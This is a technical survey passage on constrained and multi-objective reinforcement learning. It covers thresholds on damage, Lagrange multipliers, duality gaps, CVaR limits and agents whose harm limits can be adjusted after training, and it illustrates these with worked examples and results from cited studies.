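A designer can also have the agent estimate two values for each action, its expected task reward and its expected damage, and apply $u$ to them when it chooses, instead of converting the transform into rewards. This keeps task reward and damage separate, but *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that it can lead to wrong choices even in a fully predictable environment.

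A problem called value function interference can arise when two actions have equal utility but different rewards. For example, a late decision might lead to run totals of either 10 reward and 0 damage, or 40 reward and 6 damage. If the utility function deducts 30 when damage exceeds 4, both outcomes have a utility of 10, so the agent may choose between them at random. Its estimate for the preceding state is then the average, 25 reward and 3 damage, which has a utility of 25 because the damage is within the limit. At an earlier decision, the agent would turn down a guaranteed utility of 20 to reach this state, although it can never get more than 10 from it.

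This error cannot occur with a single reward, because equally good actions then have the same expected reward. With a linear utility function, the averaging does not affect which action is best. The error also cannot occur with the payments described earlier, because the agent learns only one number for each action, and both late actions have a utility of 10.

Random outcomes can cause a similar error even when there is no tie. As in the earlier comparison, an agent that averages before applying $u$ prefers Gamble, because the accident doesn't show in the average. With a deduction of 30, an agent that learns from the payments chooses Careful.

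van Remmerden and colleagues keep the totals separate without making this error. Their agent estimates how likely each combination of future totals is, adds what it has already accumulated, applies the utility function to each combination, and only then averages. With 11 levels per objective, two objectives require 121 combinations and three require 1,331, which limits the method to a few objectives.

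One study trained an agent under a utility transform to plan 50 years of maintenance for a simulated Amsterdam quay wall with 13 wooden parts. The utility function penalized a probability of collapse above 10% over the whole period, with a larger penalty above 20%. In 5,000 test runs, the agent's average cost was 0.93 times that of replacing every part, compared with 1.48 for the best rule based on current practice. Its average probability of collapse was higher, at 2.8% compared with 1.0% for the rule. The threshold permits this because reducing the risk further below 10% has no value. The average stayed well below the threshold, but some runs exceeded it.

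With 26 parts, the agent did worse than the maintenance rule on both cost and risk. Van Remmerden and colleagues think it had not learned a stable policy and suggest that the threshold gave it too little guidance. A smoother utility function, which always rewarded lower risk, led to stable training on the same wall.

If the limit applies to average damage over many runs, the agent needs more than a memory of the current run to decide correctly. Suppose the limit is 4 units, and each run starts with either 0 or 6 units of damage, with equal probability. The agent can then rest, or work for a reward of 3 and do 2 more units of damage. If it works after only one of the two outcomes, the average is 4, which meets the limit. But an agent that receives a flat deduction when its own total exceeds 4 works after both, which raises the average to 5. When it starts at 0, working brings its total to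 only 2. When it starts at 6, it has already exceeded the limit, so more damage adds no further deduction. The right decision after one outcome depends on what the agent would do after the other, and the record of a single run does not include that.

### Shaping rewards

Designers often add small extra rewards for progress, called shaping rewards, to speed up learning. A common method sets each extra reward equal to the change in some measure of progress, so their sum over a run depends only on the measure's first and last values. Under suitable conditions, adding these rewards does not change which policy is best.

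Vamplew and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold when a non-linear utility function acts on the combined rewards. If shaping adds 2 to every completed run, the earlier agent with a target return of 10 will aim for a true return of 8. Under an ordinary sum, the extra 2 would make no difference because it would be the same for every policy. Vamplew and colleagues suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective, so that the agent can still calculate the true utility. Another option is to add the shaping reward after applying the utility function, because at that stage the agent has an ordinary task with a single reward.

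These rewards closely resemble shaping rewards, which are also differences between successive values. They affect the best policy because the final value remains in the sum. The usual shaping method sets that value to zero when the run ends, which here would cancel the 30 in the last step and remove the threshold.

### Discounting

The per-step rewards add up to the utility of the return only if there is no discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$, a penalty of 30 counts as 24.3 in the third step but only 1.4 in the thirtieth, so the agent can reduce it by delaying the breach. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the penalty by $\gamma^t$. The correction grows with $t$. At $\gamma=0.99$, it multiplies the penalty by about 150 after 500 steps, which could cause the same numerical difficulties as a very large $n$.

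Discounting damage can hide a breach, as with the accident of 30 units that was counted as within a limit of 4. It can also hide a risk that builds up slowly. In the maintenance study, the agent adds up the logarithms of the yearly survival probabilities, which gives the logarithm of the probability of survival over the whole period. Discounting gives later years less weight, so the wall appears safer than it is. For a constant 0.5% risk of collapse each year, the apparent risk over 50 years is as follows.

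| Discount factor | Apparent probability of collapse |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.9% |
| 0.975 | 13.4% |
| 0.99 | 18.0% |
| 0.995 | 19.9% |
| 1 (the true value) | 22.2% |

A factor of 0.9 makes this plan appear to meet the 10% limit, although its true risk is more than twice that. Even a factor of 0.995 moves its apparent risk just below 20%, where the smaller penalty applies.

van Remmerden and colleagues trained agents with these five factors on a simpler structure with eight identical parts. Lower factors generally led to policies with a higher true probability of collapse. The agents seemed to meet the threshold more easily during training, so they had less reason to reduce the risk further. With an ordinary sum of rewards, discounting would still make future harm count for less, but a threshold can make the agent ignore the remaining risk entirely once the discounted total is low enough.

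The separate discount factors mentioned earlier avoid this if the factor for damage is 1. Sootla and colleagues used that value in all their experiments, so damage reduced the budget by its full amount no matter when it occurred.

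## Stating the threshold as a constraint on the average

For some harms, such as a fleet's repair costs, only the average over many runs matters. The designer can then constrain the average instead of each run. The agent must maximize reward using a policy whose expected harm stays within the limit.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained problem for short, is an ordinary one with a separate count of harm and a limit on its expected total. With a limit of 4, the problem is

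$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[D] \le 4 .$$

This is a utility transform at the level of the average (SER), with the function

$$u(\mathbb{E}[X],\mathbb{E}[D]) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}[X] & \text{if } \mathbb{E}[D] \le 4,\\ -\infty & \text{if } \mathbb{E}[D] > 4.\end{cases}$$

The infinite deduction replaces the earlier $P$, so no amount of task reward can make up for a breach. A learning algorithm can't do much with it directly, because a policy with a mean of 4.1 scores the same as one with a mean of 400. The usual way round this is the Lagrangian, which puts a price $\lambda$, the multiplier, on the excess:

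$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[D] - 4), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the $\lambda \ge 0$ that makes its score as low as possible. If mean damage is above 4, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without bound, which drives the score to minus infinity. If mean damage is at most 4, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the task return. The lowest score over all $\lambda \ge 0$ is therefore the $u$ above. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári starts from this step and asks whether constrained problems can be rewritten as ordinary ones.

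In practice, the algorithm plays both sides. It trains the agent for a while at the current price, measures the mean damage $\bar D$ of recent runs, and changes the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar D - 4)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while there is slack.

Between two updates $\lambda$ is fixed, so the agent can train with any standard algorithm on $x_t - \lambda d_t$, an ordinary reward with a penalty for harm. With a constraint, the designer chooses the permitted harm and the threshold determines the size of the penalty, instead of choosing the penalty and having to accept the harm that results. If all task rewards double, a fixed penalty becomes half as large relative to them, as the earlier example with the adjustable accident rate showed, but the multiplier doubles too, so the permitted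 harm stays the same.

### The running example

As before, a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per unit of damage selects Rough when $\lambda$ is below one sixth and Gamble when it is above, and never selects Careful. Neither Rough nor Gamble solves the constrained problem, because Rough does far too much damage and Gamble leaves one unit of the permitted average unused. The best solution chooses at random before each run, playing Rough with probability $1/12$ and Gamble with probability $11/12$. Its mean damage is $(15 + 11\times 3)/12 = 4$, exactly the limit, and its mean task return is $(14 + 11\times 12)/12$, or about 12.17. No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only best choice. Even when $\lambda$ is exactly one sixth, Rough, Gamble and every mixture of them score 11.5.

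The Lagrange multiplier never converges under the update rule either. The following rounds start from a multiplier of zero with $\eta = 0.01$, and assume the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier every time.

| Round | Price $\lambda$ | Policy | Mean damage | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Rough | 15 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.11 | Rough | 15 | +0.11 |
| 3–8 | 0.22 down to 0.17 | Gamble | 3 | −0.01 each round |
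| 9 | 0.16 | Rough | 15 | +0.11 |
| 10–20 | 0.27 down to 0.17 | Gamble | 3 | −0.01 each round |
| 21 | 0.16 | Rough | 15 | +0.11 |

From round 9 on, Rough comes up once every twelve rounds, so the average over a full cycle is the correct mixture. But a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either Gamble or Rough. One time in twelve, that policy is Rough, which does nearly four times the permitted damage.

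The value around which the multiplier oscillates is still useful, because it measures how much task reward one more unit of permitted harm would add. For example, raising the limit from 4 to 5 would allow Rough in two runs out of twelve and add one sixth to the mean task return. A user who finds the multiplier surprisingly high may want to reconsider the limit. If the multiplier keeps rising, the limit may be impossible to meet. All three policies exceed a limit of 2 on average, so with that limit every update raises the multiplier.

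### Why the right price isn't enough

For each value of the multiplier $\lambda$, we take the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. In the example, this maximum is the larger of $14-11\lambda$ and $12+\lambda$, since Careful's score of 10 is never the highest. The maximum is smallest at $\lambda = 1/6$, where it equals 12.17, the same as the best permitted task return. In general, this minimum could be higher than the best permitted return, and the difference is the duality gap.

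*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if all rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. Gamble, with its mean of 3, is such a policy. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their returns, so the proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Returns and harms are weighted sums of these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by a third policy, so the problem is linear in the frequencies.

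The result also extends to neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in every state, its frequencies are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap stays small. At $\gamma = 0.99$, however, that bound is $100\epsilon$.

Finding the best multiplier and then solving the resulting ordinary problem may not solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári explains that an ordinary problem always has a best policy that involves no chance, while a constrained problem may need one that does. His example has two states, only the next step counts, and the average of a second measure must not be negative. In the right-hand state, the agent earns 1 on both the task and the second measure. In the left-hand state, it can stay and earn nothing, or move and earn 1 on the task but lose 1 on the second measure.

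Suppose three quarters of runs start in the left-hand state. Always moving from there breaks the limit, while never moving stays within it and earns 0.25. Moving in one third of those runs earns 0.5 and meets the limit exactly. If only half of the runs started in the left-hand state, the agent could always move. What it should do there therefore depends on how often runs start in the other state, a dependence that never arises with a single reward.

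Szepesvári compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy gives her the same expected winnings, but Bob can exploit any strategy except the even one by changing his own. Likewise, when the Lagrange multiplier is one sixth, the agent in the running example is indifferent between all mixtures of Rough and Gamble, but the one-in-twelve mixture is the only one an opponent can't exploit by changing the multiplier.

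Defenders of penalties cite the reward hypothesis. Szepesvári notes that constrained problems go directly against its narrow reading, which is that one reward function suffices for any problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows, for a wider class of problems, that no reward depending only on the state and action can express them.

A designer may well dislike a policy that chooses actions at random. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability, for example when chance decides what a customer sees on a website. In the running example, ruling out randomness reduces the reward only a little, because Gamble alone earns 12. In other problems it reduces the reward much more, and it can also make the search harder. With a single limit, checking whether any policy meets it is easy with or without randomness, because the designer only has to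 solve an ordinary problem with the limited quantity as the reward. With two limits, the check is NP-hard if the designer rules out randomness. With a large number of constraints that each have their own discount factor, it is NP-hard even if randomness is allowed, so the earlier advice to discount task and harm separately becomes computationally hard to apply to dozens of harms.

### The monitoring problem

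Some realistic problems also need mixtures. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to watch two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and return to a base, $R_0$, as much as it can. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The objective is to maximize time at the base while spending at least a third of the time in each region, so the limits here are minimums.

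In the solution, the agent chooses between its two available actions with equal probability, so it spends a third of its time in each place.

Suppose a designer tries to get this behaviour from a weighted reward that gives 1 for a step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for a step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for a step in $R_2$.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Requirements met? |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | At the base half of the time | No |
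| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | Stays in $R_1$ forever | No |
| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | Stays in $R_2$ forever | No |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Only by luck |

If both weights are equal and above 1, staying in either region forever is still optimal. The optimal multipliers are weights of exactly 1, at which every step earns the same reward wherever the agent is. Every policy is then optimal, including the correct one, so the reward provides no basis for choosing between them.

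Calvo-Fullana and the same three co-authors had earlier proved the absence of a duality gap and concluded that methods which update a multiplier converge to the optimal solution. Their later paper qualifies that conclusion: the methods find the optimal value, and their behavior over time is optimal on average, but the policy at any given moment may not be optimal.

### Keeping the multiplier running

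Their remedy is to give the policy the multipliers as an additional input and to go on updating them after training.

During training, the program draws random multipliers along with the agent's state and uses those multipliers to compute the agent's reward. The agent can use any ordinary algorithm to learn the best behaviour for all multipliers in the range. The required shares of time do not affect the learned behaviour, because they only add a constant to the reward.

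All multipliers start at zero. After the agent has acted for a fixed number of steps, the program raises the multiplier of each region that received too little time and lowers the others. If the agent has neglected $R_1$, the multiplier for $R_1$ rises until it passes 1, and the agent then goes there and stays until the multiplier falls again. Each multiplier thus records how far the agent is behind on one requirement for the long-run average. The remaining budget in Sauté RL plays the same role for the total of one run.

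Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a theorem about this procedure under three assumptions:

- Some policy meets every requirement with room to spare.
- The distance between a step's reward and its requirement never exceeds a bound $B$.
- The average measured between two updates is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. (An appendix replaces this with a long enough interval between updates.)

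The long-run averages along the agent's path then meet every requirement with probability one, and the expected task reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible.

A smaller $\eta$ therefore lowers the bound on the loss but makes the price rise more slowly. If we treat each run of the running example as one step, the damage in a run differs from the limit by at most 26, a difference reached when Gamble has its accident. With $\eta=0.01$, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 3.4 per run, which is nearly the whole difference between Rough and Careful. With $\eta=0.001$, it is at most 0.34, but the price takes 16 rounds instead of 2 to first pass one sixth, and the agent plays Rough in all 16.

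The guarantee covers only the whole path of an agent that keeps updating its multipliers forever. The agent may exceed a limit for long periods if it makes up for them later, which is acceptable for a patrol or a fleet's repair bill. The theorem gives no assurance about a single policy taken out of the process, such as one frozen and shipped in a product.

Another option is to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each run. In the running example, storing one full cycle of twelve policies would be enough. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider storing the whole sequence impractical for large neural networks, and they know of no easy way to merge the networks into one.

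They also tested the small monitoring problem with an ordinary method, which adjusts the policy a little after each change of the multiplier. The multiplier for $R_1$ passed 1 at around attempt 382,000, but the agent didn't change its behaviour until around attempt 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, and the temporary shortfall was larger than with a policy that has already learned what to do for every multiplier value and can switch at once.

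In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. In 100 independent runs of 200,000 steps, it met all four requirements every time. The test was fairly easy, since the requirements added up to only half of its time and there was no task reward to compete with them.

### When a fixed penalty is exact

A fixed penalty per unit of harm gives the same result as a constraint when the best policy at the optimal penalty is unique. If the limit in the running example were 3 instead of 4, Gamble would meet it exactly and would be the only best policy at every penalty above one sixth. At a limit of 4, the best solution is a mixture, and no fixed penalty gives the same result as the constraint. A designer usually can't tell in advance which case applies.

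A penalty on the average itself works in both cases, provided that it is zero within the limit and has a sharp corner there:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \kappa\,\max(0,\ \mathbb{E}[D]-4).$$

To see why, let $\lambda^*$ be the optimal multiplier and $V^*$ the best permitted task return. If there is no duality gap, no policy has a Lagrangian above $V^*$ when the multiplier is $\lambda^*$. A policy that exceeds the limit by $e$ therefore has a task return of at most $V^* + \lambda^* e$. Subtracting the penalty $\kappa e$ leaves a score of at most $V^* - (\kappa-\lambda^*)\,e$, which is less than $V^*$ if $\kappa > \lambda^*$. In that case, every policy with the highest score stays within the limit and has a task return of $V^*$.

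In the running example, any $\kappa$ above one sixth is large enough, so the designer no longer has to find one right value. With $\kappa=1$, Rough scores 3, Gamble 12 and the one-in-twelve mixture 12.17, which is the best score available. With $\kappa=0.1$, Rough scores highest, at 12.9. Unlike the bonus in IP3O, this penalty gives the agent no reason to stay further below the limit than the user asked.

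The corner causes practical difficulties, however. A tiny change in the measured average switches the whole penalty on or off. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also warn that the large coefficients such methods rely on can amplify errors in the estimated direction of improvement. Squaring the excess rounds off the corner, but the penalty is then no longer exact. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}$ times the squared excess, the best mixture in the example exceeds the limit by $1/(6\kappa)$, so mean damage is 4.17 for $\kappa = 1$ and stays above 4 for any finite $\kappa$.

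The same penalty appears if the opponent can choose a multiplier on the constraint only between 0 and $\kappa$. The opponent picks 0 when the policy is within the limit and $\kappa$ when it is beyond it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states this connection in general form. If some policy stays strictly within all limits, a constrained problem is equivalent to maximising the worst case over a set of linear utilities, as long as the set contains an optimal multiplier. It is safer to make the set somewhat larger, because with a maximum multiplier of exactly one sixth, Rough ties with the best mixture at 12.17 even though it breaks the limit.

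A threshold on the average therefore corresponds to a range of linear utilities, with each policy judged by the one least favourable to it.

### How well current methods keep to the limit

Most methods for training neural networks under a constraint still adjust a multiplier, and their main weakness is the delay between a breach and its correction. The agent can behave unsafely until the multiplier has grown large enough, and is then too cautious until the multiplier has shrunk.

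The method of Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO, adds a squared penalty to the usual multiplier while the agent is over the limit. If $g$ is the excess, the effective price becomes

$$\lambda + \alpha\,w\,\max(0,\,g),$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The weight $w$ is large when changing the network's parameters hardly affects the harm, and small when it affects the harm a lot. The agent thus takes firm steps back where it would otherwise recover slowly, and gentle ones where it might overshoot. The extra term vanishes within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that it leaves the solutions of the standard optimality conditions unchanged, so the multiplier still does the long-term work and the squared penalty need not be exact.

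CSPO was tested on nine simulated robot tasks with a limit of 25, and each algorithm was trained with five random seeds for 10 million steps. PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with an ordinary multiplier, is the most informative comparison because CSPO reduces to it when $\alpha$ is 0. For six of the tasks, the table gives average results near the end of training and the number of training rounds in which average harm was above 25.

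| Task | CSPO: return | CSPO: harm | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: harm | Rounds over the limit (CSPO / PPO-Lagrangian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 | 24.5 | 3,134 | 24.3 | 123 / 122 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,008 | 15.5 | 1,841 | 24.6 | 40 / 110 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 91 | 4.8 | 64 | 30.5 | 20 / 28 |
| Car to goal | 27.1 | 24.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 | 117 / 141 |
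| Point to goal | 23.8 | 23.7 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 66 / 112 |
| Point to button | 10.2 | 24.4 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 104 / 83 |

CSPO ended within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian was above it on four. On six tasks, CSPO was also the fastest of six algorithms to return to the limit after a breach. But on the half-cheetah, another method, FOCOPS, earned 2,871, far more than CSPO, and its harm of 20.3 was still within the limit. On a humanoid robot, two of the other algorithms had fewer rounds over the limit than CSPO.

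The last column matters more to a designer than the final averages. Belouadah and colleagues calculate the frequency of violations after the first 30% of training, which would leave 350 of the 500 rounds. The ant trained with CSPO exceeded the limit in about a third of those rounds, although its final average was 24.5. Some of these breaches are probably noise, since each round's average comes from 20,000 steps. But the theory implies this pattern for a policy that hovers around a limit, and a designer who stops at an arbitrary round may well pick a policy that exceeds it. It would be wise to test the chosen policy separately, or to train with a limit somewhat stricter than the real one.

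CSPO also has a parameter, $\alpha$, whose value has no obvious meaning to the user. Belouadah and colleagues set it to 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for the others. An automatic rule for choosing $\alpha$ kept to the limit about as well but didn't consistently improve the reward. A badly chosen starting value for the multiplier can also hurt performance. When it started at 0.1, CSPO remained too cautious and caused less harm than the limit allowed, although PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to the starting value.

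### Good averages with disastrous runs

Even a method that met the limit in every round could still have runs with damage well above it, because the limit applies only to the average. In the running example, the best constrained solution has a mean damage of exactly 4, but about 9% of its runs have an accident with a damage of 30. The constraint allows these accidents as long as enough other runs do no damage.

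The common reply is to constrain the average over the worst runs instead of over all of them. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share $\epsilon$ of outcomes. With $\epsilon=10\%$, it is the mean damage of the worst tenth of runs, and with $\epsilon=100\%$ it is the ordinary mean.

| Policy | Mean of all runs | Mean of the worst half | Mean of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
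| Rough | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gamble | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Careful | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rough in 1 run of 12, otherwise Gamble | 4 | 8 | 28.75 |

Only Careful satisfies a CVaR limit of 4 over the worst tenth of runs, or even over the worst half. This is the first constraint in this example on an aggregate over many runs to select Careful. It does so because CVaR depends on how much the runs vary, and Careful's runs are all alike.

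Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, show how weakly a limit on the mean controls the worst cases. If harm can't be negative and its mean is at most 4, the worst tenth of runs can still average up to 40. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, learns the whole distribution of future harm and adjusts the multiplier by the CVaR of recent runs:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon - \text{limit})\big).$$

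They calculate this CVaR from actual outcomes rather than the agent's own estimates, so that errors in those estimates don't distort the penalty.

On ten simulated robot tasks with a harm limit of 25, SL-SAC caused the least harm in seven and kept competitive returns. On the task that gives an ant robot a speed limit, SL-SAC had a return of 3,104 and a harm of 3.6, while the best of the other methods that stayed within the harm limit had a return of 2,846 and a harm of 10.6. These figures are averages, and comparing the worst runs would have been more informative. SL-SAC also trains its reward estimates in an unusual way, by adding noise to encourage exploration, so the results can't be attributed to CVaR alone.

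When choosing an action, the agent weighs its task value against the CVaR of the harm still to come. Harm already done in the run affects this choice only through the multiplier, which is the same for all runs at a given time, so an agent gets no signal that it has used up most of its budget. Controlling the worst totals precisely requires a memory of past harm, as run-level thresholds do.

The designer must also choose $\epsilon$, the fraction of worst runs that CVaR averages. If Gamble's accident happened in 1% of runs instead of 10%, the worst tenth would average 3, and Gamble would satisfy a limit of 4 despite accidents of 30. A smaller $\epsilon$ would make Gamble fail the limit, but the CVaR would be harder to estimate. According to a bound by Keswani and colleagues, errors in the learned distribution can grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in the CVaR, which is about 3 for the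 worst tenth and 10 for the worst hundredth. With $\epsilon=1\%$, a record of 100 runs also contains only one run from the tail.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) drops limits on expected totals for this reason and requires the agent to stay out of unsafe states at all times. The agent learns a safety value alongside the task value, and this caps what it can gain from the task. In theory, the resulting policy never leaves the safe region. The paper reports close to zero violations in tests with neural networks. The method is better suited to harms that can be detected from a single state, such as a robot leaving its lane, than to damage that builds up unnoticed, unless the designer adds the running total to the state.

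## Learning many policies and choosing the threshold afterwards

A designer often has to set a limit before knowing which limits the agent can meet. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a robot's motors, where it is hard to tell in advance how much effort a task will take. With multi-policy learning, the agent learns a policy for each of many limits, and the user picks one after seeing what the policies do.

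### The argument for keeping the threshold outside the reward

Vamplew and colleagues use the ability to choose a threshold after training as a main argument for utility transforms. Their example is an agent with a target return $\omega$, whose utility is $-|\omega-\text{return}|$. A designer could write the target into the reward, but they object that this "would not be amenable to multi-policy learning". If $\omega$ is instead a parameter of the utility function, one training process can find the best policies for many values of $\omega$.

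Researchers call the result a coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function under consideration. It can contain far fewer policies than there are utility functions, because the same policy may be best for many limits.

The parameter can also be something other than a limit, such as the discount factor or the share of worst outcomes in CVaR. In the earlier mining example, it is $h$, the estimated damage a breach would do to the company's reputation. Vamplew and colleagues consider three simpler formulations and find a problem with each. A strict constraint would forbid a breach even if the payoff were enormous. A negative reward equal to the contractual penalty would leave out the company's reputation. Making reputation a separate objective would require a measure of it, which may be very difficult to define.

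Learning a policy for each of many values of $h$ makes the managers' decision easier. Suppose that normal operations earn 100 and always fulfil the contract, while a risky exploration earns 150 on average but breaches the contract in 40% of runs. With a contractual penalty of 50, exploration has an expected utility of $150-0.4\,(50+h)$, which is above 100 as long as $h$ is below 75. The managers only have to judge whether the damage to their reputation is more or less than 75, rather than give an exact figure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer would have settled this before training, probably without asking them.

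Vamplew and colleagues present this as a proposal and report no experiments. They point to existing algorithms that could do the learning.

### One experience, many limits

These algorithms store each step's raw measurements without applying a limit. In the earlier run, damage of 2, 1 and 3 brought the total to 2, then 3, then 6. A program can use this record to calculate the rewards under any limit, given a deduction of 30.

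| Limit | Payment in step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network takes the limit as an input, along with the state and the damage so far, and can learn from the same run once for every row. After training, the user changes the agent's behaviour by changing the limit.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes such a network for linear utilities. This conditioned network takes a list of weights as input and estimates a separate future total for each objective. It trains on each stored experience with two sets of weights, the current set and a randomly chosen earlier one. The current weights help the agent adapt quickly, and the earlier ones keep it from forgetting what it learned.

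They tested it on a simulated mine cart that collects two ores, sells them at a base and uses fuel. The prices changed while the agent was learning. There are infinitely many possible prices, but they fall into seven regions with one best policy each, so seven policies are enough for a coverage set. The table gives the regret averaged over ten repetitions. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent earned.

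| Method | Gradual, constant price changes | Rare, large price changes |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained only on current prices | 0.398 | 0.324 |
| Conditioned network | 0.222 | 0.253 |
| Conditioned network without earlier prices | 0.221 | 0.347 |
| A growing collection of separate networks | 0.718 | 0.255 |

The conditioned network reduced regret by 44% when prices changed constantly and by 22% when they changed rarely. With constant changes, the reduction was 73% over the last 250,000 steps. Separate networks did about as well when they had time to learn each set of prices, but failed when prices changed constantly. Training on earlier prices helped only when changes were rare, because frequent changes already kept the agent from settling into a single policy.

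These savings are reductions in the reward lost during learning. Abels and colleagues did not measure how many training steps a designer would save compared with training a separate agent to completion for each set of weights.

Reusing experience also works only if the agent's experience is relevant. An agent trained under a limit of 4 will rarely have continued working after 5 or 10 units of damage, so its records contain little about how to behave under a limit of 15. Abels and colleagues addressed this by adding a second store that keeps complete runs with very different returns. This store lowered the conditioned network's regret from 0.253 to 0.180 when price changes were rare and large. It made almost no difference when prices changed constantly, because the recent experiences were already varied enough.

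### A single table for all limits

In a small task with known probabilities, the designer can use value iteration instead of a network. Value iteration fills in a table of values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. For a run-level limit with a flat deduction, one table can cover every limit.

An agent that has done 3 units of damage under a limit of 4 and one that has done 9 under a limit of 10 both have 1 unit of budget left, so in the same state they should act the same way. The table therefore needs only the state and the remaining budget. To find the best policy for a limit of 10, the user starts with a budget of 10.

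For 1,000 states and whole-unit limits from 0 to 30, this table has 32,000 entries, one for each state with each of the 31 budgets or with the budget exceeded. Separate tables for the 31 limits would have 527,000 entries in total. The budget-tracking agents of Sootla and colleagues could work with new limits after training for the same reason. Covering different values of the mining company's $h$ would require another dimension in the table, because $h$ changes the size of the deduction and not the point at which it applies.

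### Sweeping the limit in the running example

With a deduction of $K=30$ for any run that exceeds the limit, the three policies have the following expected utilities.

| Limit on a run's damage | Rough | Gamble | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | −16 | **9** | −20 |
| 4 to just under 15 | −16 | 9 | **10** |
| 15 to just under 30 | **14** | 9 | 10 |
| 30 or more | **14** | 12 | 10 |

All three policies are in the coverage set, but a sweep over linear penalties would find only Rough and Gamble. A conditioned network would therefore never produce Careful, no matter how many linear weights it was trained on.

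The first row shows a risk of letting users adjust the limit. A cautious user who lowers it from 4 to 3 switches the agent from Careful to Gamble. Mean damage falls from 4 to 3, but one run in ten now has an accident with damage of 30. Rough and Careful are certain to exceed the new limit, so they always lose the 30 points, while Gamble loses them only one time in ten. If every safe policy slightly exceeds the limit and every breach carries the same penalty, the agent does best by gambling on avoiding a breach.

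A bigger deduction makes this worse. When the limit is below 4, Gamble leads Careful by $2+0.9K$, so raising $K$ from 30 to 300 increases its lead from 29 to 272. Penalizing the size of the breach helps. With a penalty of 2 for each unit above a limit of 3, Careful scores 8, Gamble 6.6 and Rough −10. This stops working at very strict limits, because below about 1.1 Gamble's average excess is smaller than Careful's, and Gamble beats Careful however large the penalty per unit is.

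The designer can also add the option of not starting, which earns nothing and does no damage. Gamble still beats this option at $K=30$, with 9 points against 0, and loses to it only when $K$ is above 120. A simpler precaution is to show the user how often the selected policy breaks the selected limit, and by how much. Here the user would see a breach in 10% of runs and might turn the dial back to 4.

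### Agents with adjustable thresholds

Malerba and Mannion (2021) ran the closest experimental test of Vamplew and colleagues' proposal, three years before it appeared. In *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, they applied thresholds to each run's totals. They built on Johan Källström and Fredrik Heintz's tunable agents, which take a description of the user's utility function as input but had learned only linear functions. Malerba and Mannion suggest that thresholds may be easier for users to understand than weights, since a user may find it more natural to allow zero car crashes than to give a crash a weight of −1.5.

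Malerba and Mannion's agent moves around a small grid and collects red, green and yellow items, while a second agent competes for the red ones. At the start of each run, the program draws a random utility function. After each step, it gives the agent a reward equal to the change in the utility of its accumulated rewards, as described earlier. Malerba and Mannion compared four network sizes and several families of utility function, with six agents for each combination.

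The family with thresholds includes all the linear functions, since a threshold of zero has no effect. Agents trained on either family can therefore take the same linear test. Their average utilities were as follows.

| Size of network | Trained on linear functions only | Trained on functions with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 12.8 | 8.5 |
| Small | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| Large | 24.3 | 13.9 |

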